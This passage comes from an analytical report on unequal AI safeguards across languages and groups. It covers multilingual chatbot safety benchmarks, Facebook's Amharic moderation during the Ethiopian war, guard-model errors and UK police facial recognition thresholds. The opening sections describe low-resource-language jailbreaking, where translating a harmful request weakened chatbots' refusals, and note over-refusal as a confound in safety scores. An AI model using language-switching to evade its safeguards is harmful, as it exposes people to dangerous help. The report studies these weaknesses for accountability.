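The evidence that local authors find different dangers is suggestive but not conclusive. The Indonesian benchmark IndoSafety has seven categories that standard Western lists lack, including distortions of Pancasila, the national philosophy. IndoSafety also reports that models behaved worse in colloquial Indonesian and in regional languages than in formal Indonesian. A Chinese benchmark with local values and adversarial scenarios drew unsafe answers from ChatGPT 53% of the time, against 1.6% and 3.1% for two simpler Chinese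 benchmarks. But its prompts were both harder and more local, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to culture.

### Is the gap closing?

Earlier studies, summarised by Lemofouet and colleagues, found that translating a harmful request into a low-resource language weakened chatbots' refusals. The best evidence of progress is *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, May 2026), which reported that translation alone now has little effect. IndicSafe gives this some support, since the larger models from leading companies did much better than the small open-weight ones. Grok-3 gave unsafe answers to 1% of the South Asian prompts and Claude Sonnet 4 to under 3%, against nearly half for Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5. Users of leading commercial chatbots may therefore face a much smaller language gap than users of small free models. Since people and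 organisations with little money have reason to choose free models, part of the gap may increasingly depend on price rather than language.

Researchers have also developed methods that need little data. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a guardrail for Southeast Asian languages that blocked far more harmful prompts than an English-centred one, and techniques that strengthen refusals in other languages by adjusting a small part of an existing model. Another team cut toxic output in Singlish by 99% by combining two training methods. These results suggest that companies could narrow the gap in several ways. However, researchers have barely tested these methods on African languages, and Lemofouet and colleagues expect small gains where the model learned the language poorly in pretraining. Teaching an existing model a new language can also weaken its existing safety training, even when all the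 new material is harmless.

Over-refusal makes these improvements harder to interpret. A model can do better on dangerous requests in Thai by refusing more requests of every kind in Thai, and a test without harmless prompts would show only the improvement. Few of the tests measure both how often a model answers dangerous requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

Developers publish system cards or similar reports on their models' safety, which should help to show whether the gap between English and other languages has closed. Yong and colleagues examined 24 leading models that had such reports. Of these models, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only 5 of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. That count dates from 2025, and companies may have done more than they reported. To show that the gap has closed, a system card would have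 to give separate results for each language, covering both unsafe answers and refusals of harmless requests. An average is not enough because it can hide poor results in one language. When Yong and colleagues recalculated older results for the model Vicuna, it scored 69 out of 100 for harmlessness on average over ten languages but 18 in Bengali.

### The New Delhi pledge and the Frontier Model Forum

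Companies that signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, at the time of the AI summit there in February 2026, recognised the need to strengthen models' abilities in many languages and to develop evaluations for under-represented languages and cultures. This matches the gap that the reviews document. However, the commitments are only a promise to build tests, and tests protect users only if developers fix the problems they reveal.

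In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a brief covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and serious cyberattacks. The Forum acknowledges that safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English, and then only in a handful of high-resource ones, and that most multilingual benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages.

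Several of the Forum's recommendations address weaknesses found in the joint test. The Forum wants developers to validate AI judges separately for each language, report results by language instead of as one score, and have native speakers with expertise in the relevant danger write and grade the tests. It also wants developers to test the bare model and the finished product separately. A chatbot usually consists of a model and additional filters, and it remains unclear whether the model or the filters fail when safety weakens outside English.

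Nobody can test every language in depth, so the Forum proposes tiers. Full coverage would go to high-priority languages, chosen by criteria such as number of speakers, presence of dangerous actors, diversity of scripts and available resources. Additional languages would get basic coverage, and low-resource languages would get a minimum safety floor and some investment in research. The Forum recommends broader coverage for tests of deliberate attacks, since an attacker can use any language, even one that few people ordinarily use.

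That reasoning is based on security, and it only partly serves the speakers. An attacker who switches to Igala to get help with a weapon threatens everyone, so developers have a selfish reason to make refusals work in Igala. That reason does not extend to giving Igala speakers sound advice about medicines or answering their harmless questions, because a model that refused every request in Igala would satisfy the security aim. The Forum's criteria include the number of speakers, but available resources also count towards priority, which favours languages that already have better coverage.

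Progress was modest when the Forum wrote its brief, which contains no new tests or results. Its plans for future work include training more experts and agreeing on what to disclose. The Forum reports that existing multilingual efforts concentrate on harms such as hate speech and child safety, and often rely on translation from English. The MLCommons benchmark that supplied most of the non-jailbreaking prompts for the joint test covered English, French and Chinese, with Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese planned. None of the planned languages is African. The Forum set no deadlines and didn't say which languages would belong to each tier.

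## Facebook's content moderation in Ethiopia

Researchers tested chatbots in Amharic and Swahili under controlled conditions. Facebook's weaknesses in poorly covered languages have a longer record and coincided with mass killing, first in Myanmar. In 2017 the country's army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh in a campaign of murder and arson. The next year, a UN fact-finding mission reported that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people seeking to spread hate and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), an independent assessment that Facebook commissioned concluded that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. Facebook agreed that it should do more, so it knew of the danger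 before war broke out in Ethiopia in 2020.

### Ranking and detection

Two AI systems affect how far a hateful post spreads on Facebook. One ranks posts by predicting how likely each user is to comment on, share or otherwise react to them, and places those with the highest predictions near the top of the feed. In December 2017 Facebook rebuilt this system around a measure it called "meaningful social interactions", which favours comments and other exchanges between users. The other system, a classifier, estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, such as the ban on hate speech. When the estimate is high, Facebook can delete the post, show it to fewer people or pass it to a human moderator.

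Facebook can rank posts with very little knowledge of their language, because comments and shares are as easy to count in Amharic as in English, and an angry reply is an interaction just as praise is. But to detect harmful posts, the company has to collect examples in each language and pay people who know it to label them, which is slow. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes a study of the Ethiopian war in which seven experts took part in labelling 340 posts, from a collection of 5.5 million, over four months.

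Suppose a rumour about a neighbour appears in a language that Facebook's hate speech detector handles poorly. As people argue about the post, the ranking system shows it to more people, who join the argument. The detector gives the post a low score, so no moderator reviews it. Facebook also reduces the reach of posts that its technology identifies as probable hate speech, according to the company statement *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia* (Ndegwa and Smith, 2021). A poor detector therefore weakens both removal and demotion.

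Facebook had other ways to slow the spread of posts that work in any language. Ndegwa and Smith list one, which limits the spread of posts that have passed through a chain of two or more people. Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) quotes an internal document about "soft actions", which are measures short of deletion. According to the document, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg did not want to apply them broadly, and the company would not launch them if they reduced user interaction too much. The document lists Ethiopia among the countries for temporary experiments. Facebook could therefore have slowed dangerous posts without understanding them, and it held back partly for commercial reasons.

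### Warnings and internal documents

Fighting began in November 2020 between Ethiopia's federal government and the forces of Tigray, a northern region governed by the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF). It spread to the neighbouring Amhara and Afar regions and continued until a truce in November 2022. Amnesty cites an estimate of up to 600,000 civilian deaths.

Outsiders had warned Facebook before the war. David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, urged social media companies to create channels for Ethiopian civil society groups to report dangerous posts quickly. In June 2020 digital rights organisations wrote to Facebook, warning that posts circulating in Ethiopia could lead to physical violence against minorities. They asked the company to stop amplifying incitement, temporarily change its sharing functions and assess its own effect on human rights. The same month,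 the murder of the Oromo singer Hachalu Hundessa set off a surge of posts calling for revenge, and mobs attacked people. Facebook translated its community standards into Amharic only after these attacks.

The best evidence of what Facebook knew comes from thousands of internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021. Rest of World, a news site that saw some of them, reported that Facebook had acknowledged in 2020 that its moderation capacity in Amharic was insufficient. In 2021 staff classed Ethiopia as a country at "dire" risk of violence and scored the company's capacity there at zero out of three. Another employee noted a lack of human reviewers before that year's elections. JURIST's *African newspaper ‘The Continent’ reports Facebook failed to contain hate speech* (2021) adds that employees knew of a large disinformation network aligned with the Fano militia.

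Sources disagree about whether Facebook had classifiers for Ethiopian languages. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, writes that the company still had no hate speech or misinformation classifiers for Ethiopia in late 2021. That November, Ndegwa and Smith wrote that it had technology to identify hate speech in Amharic and Oromo, and moderators who could review posts in those languages and in Somali and Tigrinya. Crisis Group, which studies armed conflict, reports from the leaked documents that the algorithm could not adequately detect harmful posts in Amharic or Oromo. Most likely, the company had, or was introducing, classifiers that worked badly. None of these sources claims that it had one for Tigrinya.

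In the same statement, Ndegwa and Smith reported that Facebook and Instagram had acted on more than 92,000 pieces of hate speech in Ethiopia between May and October 2021, and had found about 98% of them before any user complained. That percentage covers only the posts the company acted on. If Ethiopians had posted 920,000 hateful items, the company would have acted on about a tenth of them and could still have reported 98%.

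Resources also differed between countries. Facebook was available in 110 languages but could review posts in only 70. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the company usually added languages during a crisis, although even a minimal moderation system could take up to a year to build. Ethiopia was in Facebook's highest risk category for countries, but according to Digital Watch's *The consequences of Meta’s multilingual content moderation strategies*, it did not get the kind of "war rooms" that staff used to monitor activity in the United States, India and Brazil. Facebook had activated an operations centre for Ethiopia by November 2021, a year after the war began. A company spokesperson told CNN that it had spent two years adding local staff and review capacity. Facebook's parent company, Meta, does not disclose how many people review posts in each Ethiopian language.

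### Fourteen advertisements

Global Witness' *Now is the time to kill* describes a 2022 test of part of this system, which the campaign group ran with the legal non-profit Foxglove and the researcher Dagim Afework Mekonnen. They chose 12 of the worst examples of Amharic hate speech posted on Facebook, four each attacking Amhara, Oromo and Tigrayans. Several amounted to calls for genocide. Users had already reported all 12, and Facebook had removed most. The testers submitted the sentences as advertisements scheduled for a future date and deleted each one after learning Facebook's decision, so nobody saw the ads.

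Facebook approved all 12 advertisements. A spokesperson said the company should not have approved them. A week later the testers submitted two more, which Facebook also approved within hours. A sample of 14 is small, but if the review had independently caught one in five such advertisements, all 14 would have passed only about 4% of the time. The examples were also blatant, so they should have been easier to catch than ordinary hate speech.

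The test doesn't measure how many ordinary posts Facebook missed, because advertisements go through a separate review and these were images of text. But Facebook holds advertisements to a stricter standard, so Global Witness reasonably infers that it was no better at detecting posts. The group did not submit English advertisements for comparison, so the test alone can't show a gap between languages. Global Witness had found the same failure in Burmese earlier that year, more than four years after the atrocities in Myanmar.

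### The killing of Meareg Amare

Meareg Amare was a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, in the Amhara region. In October 2021 Facebook posts gave his name, photograph and workplace and accused him of links with the TPLF. Gathimba (2026) writes in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that users called him a snake. Some complained that the posts would only warn him, and urged others to act quickly. His son, Abrham Meareg, asked Facebook several times to remove the posts. On 3 November a group of men followed the professor home from the university and shot him dead outside his house.

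Better automatic detection might not have helped. A post that names a man and accuses him of supporting a rebel party may contain no slur, so a hate speech classifier could easily miss it. His son had already reported the posts. The missing protection was a person who could read the reports, recognise the danger and act within three weeks. Digital Watch notes that at the end of 2021 Ethiopia had the platform's lowest completion rate for user reports. A member of an Ethiopian group that Meta had given a special reporting channel told Amnesty that the company was extremely slow and applied standards far from local reality.

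Facebook's rules may also have been inadequate. In the month of the killing, Ndegwa and Smith announced a temporary policy expansion under which Facebook would remove claims that individuals were spies, traitors or informants. They did not say when it took effect, so it is unclear whether it applied when the posts about Meareg appeared.

The case also suggests that safeguards in a language can matter to people who don't speak it. Meareg needed protection from posts in a language his attackers could read, whatever language he spoke at home. Ndegwa and Smith stress that less than 10% of Ethiopians used Facebook, but a person doesn't need an account to become the target of a post.

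### The lawsuit in Kenya

Sama, a contractor in Nairobi, moderated Facebook content for much of sub-Saharan Africa. So in December 2022 Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation, petitioned Kenya's High Court. Tekle is an Ethiopian legal adviser at Amnesty who lives in Kenya. Facebook posts had falsely accused him of being a TPLF agent, and he says he can't safely return home.

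The petitioners allege that Facebook's algorithm recommends incitement to violence and that Meta's failure to remove it led to deaths. They also allege that Meta treats users in Africa worse than users elsewhere, which they call discrimination under the Kenyan constitution. The court would have to decide whether unequal protection, the subject of the equity argument's first claim, is unlawful.

They want Meta to stop its algorithm from recommending harmful content and, as The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reports, to hire enough moderators for East and Southern Africa. They also ask for an apology for the killing and a fund of 250 billion Kenyan shillings for victims. Scoop's *Addressing Hate Speech And Incitement* converts that to $2 billion, while Amnesty gave $1.6 billion in 2023. Exchange rates probably explain the difference.

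Meta's defence so far is that the court has no power to hear the case. The company argued that it is a Delaware corporation with no employees or infrastructure in Kenya, that the events took place in Ethiopia, and that the Kenyan constitution does not apply to them. It added that Sama had stopped moderating for it in March 2023. Meta also called the dispute contractual, which under Facebook's terms of service would send it to a court in California.

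Judge L. N. Mugambi of the High Court of Kenya rejected these arguments in April 2025 in *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025). The judge held that the court may examine decisions by moderators in Kenya that affect human rights in other countries, and referred the petition to the Chief Justice, who appoints a bench of at least three judges for such cases. One question for that bench is whether Meta's algorithms intentionally favor some regions over others. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true.

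The court based its jurisdiction over Meta on the presence of moderators, so the petitioners would have had a weaker claim to jurisdiction if Facebook had employed nobody in Africa to check Amharic posts, even though protection would have been worse. The ruling doesn't establish whether victims could sue in Kenya over decisions that moderators make on another continent.

The High Court scheduled a hearing for 12 November 2026 on Meta's objections to the petitioners' new evidence, almost four years after they filed the case. Mereja Media's preview of the hearing, *Meta returns to Kenya’s High Court on Thursday*, reports that the court had not decided any of the allegations. In one suit by former moderators, 185 people seek compensation for poor pay and damage to their mental health, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*. The Kenyan Court of Appeal let the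 moderators' claims proceed in 2024, but allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that a judge postponed rulings in February 2026.

### How far weak moderation explains the violence

Facebook had better detection and monitoring in other countries it considered dangerous than it had in Ethiopia. Ethiopian and international groups had asked for more protection before the war, and the violence they feared then happened. This is unusually good evidence that unequal access to decisions affects who is harmed, although the groups had warned about incitement in general and not about a specific defect in the software.

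It is harder to establish whether deleting the posts would have protected Meareg. If Facebook had deleted them soon after the first report, fewer people would have seen his name and workplace. But he taught at a local university, and his attackers may have already known about him. No court has yet examined whether they had read the posts. His son's account, the timing and the comments urging haste make a connection plausible, but a causal link remains an allegation.

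The evidence for the war as a whole supports a weaker conclusion. In October 2023, a UN-appointed commission of human rights experts concluded that hate speech, especially online, stoked tensions and created a climate in which people became targets of incitement. It also found indications that Facebook had too few staff and insufficient language skills, but it recommended further investigation of how much online speech had contributed to the violence. Amnesty goes further, holding that Meta contributed to the abuses. Its judgment deserves some caution because it is an interested party in the Kenyan case and employs one of the petitioners, though the internal documents it cites come from Meta itself.

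The war and the actions of the state explain much of the violence without Facebook's algorithm. Amnesty and Human Rights Watch found that officials and security forces from the Amhara region carried out ethnic cleansing in Western Tigray, with the acquiescence of federal forces. They could do this without Facebook, just as extremists in Rwanda used a radio station to help spark a genocide in 1994, before social media existed. The Ethiopian state had also repressed independent journalism for decades, which left people more dependent on Facebook for news and less able to check rumours.

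Some of the incitement came from the prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, who in July 2021 called Tigrayan forces "weeds" and a "cancer" in a post that was still online in October 2023. A shortage of Amharic moderators is a poor explanation for why the post stayed up. Meta has said that it does not want to judge politicians' speech, and more moderators would not have changed the outcome under that policy.

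This evidence suggests that weak moderation made an existing conflict more dangerous, particularly for people named in posts, but did not cause the war. Nobody has measured how many additional deaths it led to.

### Missed abuse and silenced speech

Facebook could have made its detectors more sensitive, but a weak classifier would then have flagged more legitimate speech too. In October 2026 Sabadin and colleagues argued that missed abuse and wrongful removal share a cause, because classifiers often judge a message by its vocabulary when the harm lies in what the message does. A slur can appear in an attack or in a complaint about the attack, and a threat may contain no offensive words.

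They tested, in 11 languages, five freely available systems, including two families of guard models, which are classifiers that screen text going into or out of a chatbot. One part of the test used hateful statements without slurs or explicit insults, and the other used harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. The table gives results for the larger Qwen3Guard model and for PolyGuard.

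| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless text flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless text flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 23.0% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 5.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

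PolyGuard misses little hate in most languages, but it flags more than half of the harmless sentences. In Arabic, it flags a larger share of harmless sentences than in any other language and misses more hate than in any language except Hindi. Qwen3Guard recognises hardly any hate in Hindi. It also flags fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, so a report that measured only wrongful flagging would make Hindi speakers look the best treated.

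A different threshold would not solve this. Sabadin and colleagues calculated how often a system scores a random hateful case above a random harmless one. Perfect separation would give 100%, and guessing would give 50%. Qwen3Guard got 84% in English, 59% in Arabic and 54% in Hindi, and PolyGuard did about as badly in Arabic and Hindi. When scores separate the two so poorly, a stricter threshold mostly silences more people and a looser one mostly lets more abuse through. On the same cases, native speakers scored 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi on a comparable measure.

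Larger models widened the gap. The average across the other nine languages rose from 65% for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 81% for the larger one, while Arabic gained four points and Hindi none. Part of any gap between the best and worst language is due to chance. Even if the true error rate were 10% in all ten languages, testing 100 cases in each would produce an expected gap of 9.2 points. But chance can't explain the larger model's gap in missed hate, which was 68.6 points, compared with about 23.5 expected from chance.

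The test cases were artificial, the guard models were built for chatbots, not social media, and none of the 11 languages is Ethiopian or low-resource. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems to recognise harmful behaviour, so they would benefit if others accepted their diagnosis. They did not test whether such systems do better, but their measurements of the existing models do not depend on that.

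These errors also suppress the speech of people in rich countries. Studies reviewed by Sabadin and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English, and that one service scored many drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. English has more data than any other language, so a shortage of text can't fully explain these errors.

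The closest evidence for Ethiopian languages comes from *From Detection to Counterspeech* (Chala, 2026), which tested three publicly available classifiers on 838 posts in Amharic and Oromo from 2020 to 2025. Google's Perspective supported neither language, and on English translations it caught 52 of the 502 hateful posts it scored. A model trained on Amharic data caught 64% of the hateful posts in Amharic but only 17% of those in Oromo. Chala attributes the drop to missing training data, though Oromo also belongs to a different branch of the Afroasiatic family and uses a different script.

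Chala concludes that these tools mainly miss hate and seldom flag legitimate posts. That conclusion depends on the sample, in which 70% of the Amharic posts were hateful. The Amharic-trained model flagged 20 of the 139 harmless Amharic posts (14%), and 17 of them were counterspeech (replies that oppose hate). On a real platform, most posts are harmless. If 100 out of 10,000 posts were hateful and the model flagged only 2% of the harmless ones, it would catch 64 hateful posts and flag 198 harmless ones.

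Chala interviewed 20 fact-checkers and counter-speakers. One avoided certain phrases, even when they needed to be discussed, because the moderation system might penalize the post. Another said that appeals usually got a generic answer, if any. Political groups also report their opponents' posts in bulk, so moderators who can't judge the context may remove posts from whichever side files fewer reports.

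### Language coverage since 2025

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and greatly reduce what he called censorship. Meta's public documents do not show whether its coverage of Ethiopian languages has since grown or shrunk. Its clearest statement is still from November 2021, when it reported human review in four languages and automatic detection in two. In October 2023 Amnesty again counted four, out of the 85 languages spoken in Ethiopia. Chala, whose study appeared in September 2026, found that Meta still did not disclose which Ethiopian languages had classifiers or how well they worked.

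Gathimba reports that the 2022 truce in Tigray has collapsed, so the need for protection has returned. Outsiders can't judge Meta's readiness from its removal figures, because a figure of zero for Oromo could mean either that nobody had posted hate speech in the language or that no working classifier had checked for it.

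## Police facial recognition and who sets the error threshold

The facial recognition software that British police use has a detailed public record of errors. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software and broke down its mistakes by ethnicity, sex and age. Police chiefs learned of the results in 2024 and changed a setting to reduce the errors, then changed it back after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

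### How a face search works

In a retrospective search, an officer compares a still image of an unknown person, such as one from a security camera or doorbell, with stored photographs. In the UK these are mainly custody images, which police take of people they detain. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Laboratory's findings says that the Police National Database has about 19 million searchable images and that forces run about 25,000 searches a month. Live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by for wanted people, uses different software.

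The software converts each face into a set of numbers and compares the unknown person's numbers with those for every stored photograph. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and photographs that score above a set threshold go on a list of candidates, with the highest score first. A trained operator then compares the faces by eye and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, who should look for other evidence before acting.

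If the threshold is too high, the software leaves out the right person, and if it is too low, it returns strangers. To measure how often it returns strangers, testers search for people who have no photograph in the database, so any candidate must be wrong. The false positive rate is the share of these searches that return at least one candidate. The stranger whose photograph comes up is at risk, because police may treat them as a suspect.

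One threshold can produce different false positive rates for different groups. If developers trained the software on few faces from one group, it may be worse at telling members of that group apart, so two strangers from the group will tend to get a higher similarity score. Suppose the scores for pairs of strangers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, centred on 0.40 for Group A and on 0.45 for Group B. At a threshold of 0.70, about 135 of every 100,000 pairs from Group A are falsely matched, compared with 621 from Group B. At a threshold of 0.80, the false matches fall to 3 and 23. The stricter threshold raises the ratio between the groups from about 4.6 to about 7, but Group B has nearly 600 fewer false matches per 100,000 pairs.

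### Gender Shades and the NIST tests

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) made unequal errors in face software widely known. It tested how accurately products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classified faces as male or female, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The highest error rate among the products was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. This is a different task from finding a suspect in a database, so the figures don't show how police searches perform.

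*Gender Shades* prompted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to study group differences in face matching, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. In December 2019 NIST published its tests of 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs. When comparing two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. In database searches, African American women had the highest false positive rates. But some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the training data matters. A few of the most accurate algorithms also showed little difference between groups in database searches.

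Accuracy has since improved greatly. The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*, a February 2026 article by researchers, reports that the top 16 algorithms on NIST's leaderboard miss the right person less than 1% of the time when testers hold the false positive rate at 0.3%. These are overall rates, which can hide differences between groups.

The researchers also write that lower accuracy on non-white faces is no longer a problem in the systems the UK now uses. This is roughly true of how often the database software finds people who are in the database, but not of how often it wrongly picks people out.

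### The test of the Police National Database

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5. The test used photographs of 401 actors, extras and police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 custody images with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The Laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. With no threshold, the right person came first in all but three of the 3,513 searches.

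The false positive rates varied much more between groups. At a threshold of 0.90, nobody in any group was falsely matched. The table gives the rates at the lower thresholds. For two of those thresholds, it also gives the number of searches out of 1,000 that would return at least one wrong person if none of the people searched for were in the database.

| Group | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | Per 1,000 at 0.80 | Per 1,000 at 0.70 |
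|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% | 30 | 480 |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% | 53 | 386 |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% | 99 | 716 |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% | 4 | 268 |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% | 1 | 149 |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% | 0 | 84 |
| All Asian people | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% | 40 | 437 |
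| All Black people | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% | 55 | 510 |
| All white people | 0.0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% | 0.4 | 116 |

The press has reported that the software wrongly matches Black women almost 100 times as often as white women. That ratio applies at the 0.80 threshold, and it is imprecise because the standard error of the rate for white women is as large as the rate itself. At 0.70, the ratio is only about five, but the gap between the two groups rises from 98 errors per 1,000 searches to 567. The gap is the better measure of how many people are at risk, and the lower threshold is much worse by that measure.

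Age also matters. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for people over 41.

The harm also depends on whose images the police search for. The Laboratory calculated who would be wrongly returned as the top candidate if searches followed the mix of people arrested in England and Wales in 2020–22. At a threshold of 0.70, 13% of searches for people not in the database would return someone. Asian and Black people made up 17.5% of the arrests in these figures but would make up 56% of the wrong top candidates, while White men made up 69% of the arrests but would make up only 29%.

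These rates are probably higher on the real database at any given threshold, because it has about 100 times as many images as the test database, and the more faces the software compares, the more likely it is to find a lookalike. The balance between groups also differs. If custody images followed the same arrest figures, the national database would have about 190,000 images of Black women, six times as many as the test database, and about 13 million of white men, more than 400 times as many. Most false candidates come from the same group as the person searched for, so white men would face far more potential lookalikes than in the test. The real gap between groups might therefore be narrower, though only a test on the full database could settle this.

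No threshold can make this software treat all groups equally. At 0.90, it made no false matches, but it found only 87% of the Black people who were in the database, compared with 91% of white people and 98% of Asian people. The best compromise in the test was around 0.85, where it found 97.4% of people who were in the database and returned a wrong person in 0.2% of searches for people who were not.

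### Raising and lowering the threshold

The Laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024, according to *Police*, a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister, Sarah Jones (2026). Ministers heard of the bias that October. The Laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025. It updated the report for publication in October, and the government published it that December.

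Wilding and Boffey revealed the police response in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using documents they obtained from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), the body that coordinates UK forces. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The NPCC then raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave results "of limited benefit", and the NPCC reversed its decision.

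The sources differ slightly on dates. Wilding and Boffey write that the reversal came the month after the increase. An inspection report, summarised in Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (2026), says that the NPCC told chief constables of the change in November 2024 and lowered the threshold later that month. In either case, the stricter setting lasted only a few weeks.

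In December 2025 the Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what the current threshold was. But according to the Home Office's summary, the software finds more than 99% of people who are in the database at the setting the police use. In the Laboratory's test, the figure was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85, 99.0% at 0.80 and 99.5% at 0.75. If the Home Office took its number from that test, the police threshold is probably 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

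In another answer, also titled *Police*, Jones (2026) says that one chief constable sets the facial recognition threshold for all forces on behalf of the NPCC, and that the Home Office issues no guidance on it. The chief constable has to balance fairness against the need to find true matches.

### Are the extra leads useful?

The police have a serious case for the lower threshold. A missed match can leave a violent offender free, and facial recognition helps solve crimes. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* describes a search that identified a suspect within 10 minutes in an assault on a vulnerable woman in her home, and another that identified a man who then admitted burgling 79 properties. Operators and investigators review every candidate, so a wrong suggestion should not by itself lead to an arrest. DESIblitz reported that Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable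 who speaks for the NPCC on the database, defended the return to the original threshold.

The crimes in the factsheet don't show that the police needed the lower threshold, because a search at the higher one might have found the same men. The fall from 56% to 14% is also hard to interpret, because those figures count searches that returned a potential match, whether or not it was correct. Out of 1,000 searches, 420 no longer returned a potential match, and the published figures don't show how many of those had led to the right person.

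When the threshold fell from 0.85 to 0.70 in the Laboratory's test, the software found 24 more people in every 1,000 searches for someone in the database, and it returned a wrong person in 324 more of every 1,000 searches for someone not in it. If half of all searches were for people in the database, police would get more than 13 extra false leads for each extra true one. But the test photographs were mostly sharp and well lit. Security camera images are worse, which lowers the scores of true matches, so a high threshold would miss more people in practice than it did in the test.

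Few figures from real searches are available. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* (2025) found that about 2% of Scottish searches gave a positive match. Police Scotland ran 3,813 searches of the national database in 2023–24, before the NPCC changed the threshold. If the true rate elsewhere were also around 2%, the higher threshold could have kept all of the true matches, since 14% of searches still returned someone at that setting. But Scotland may not be typical, and the software seems more productive in London. The Metropolitan Police identified 10,431 images of suspects in the year to March 2025, 2,126 of them with facial recognition, according to New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). The London figures show that the technology helps the police, but not how much the lower threshold adds.

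In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that forces generally could not show that retrospective facial recognition had clearly improved their performance, partly because they lacked the data to evaluate it. The forces may have been right about the lost leads, but the NPCC reversed a safeguard without good evidence on how many of those leads were correct.

### Whether human review catches the errors

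Human review is the main protection that the Home Office and police rely on. The Laboratory did not test it, so nobody knows how many of the false matches in the table operators would catch. Operators are also likely to find this task hard, because the software picks the faces most similar to the suspect's from 19 million, and a wrong candidate will usually look very like the suspect.

The inspection found that investigators reviewing matches did not always look for other evidence before acting on them. In a Home Office survey of 779 database users, published at the same time, nearly two-thirds could not remember any training on facial recognition in the past year. A match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identity, but about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* adds that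 inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action. Only two forces had audited the required 1% of searches, although ten others had audited more.

Inspectors also found images in the database that police should have deleted. The people in those images can still be falsely matched, so poor record-keeping exposes more people to facial recognition searches and increases errors.

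Human review can fail to catch a false match. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his parents' home in Southampton and held him for nearly 10 hours over a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited. According to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, the software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage, and Choudhury said the man in the footage was noticeably younger and had different features. Thames Valley Police said an officer's visual assessment had also been a deciding factor (People of Color in Tech, 2026), so a person had looked at the match and accepted it.

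Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software* reports that Choudhury is suing the force for false imprisonment and breaches of data protection and equality law. Without his similarity score, it is impossible to tell whether the higher threshold would have kept him off the list. The campaign group Big Brother Watch cites another case, in which a roofer from Harlesden in London ended up in court. In November 2025 the NPCC's documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, and the inspectorate later said it could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Forces often did not keep the records on which both statements depend.

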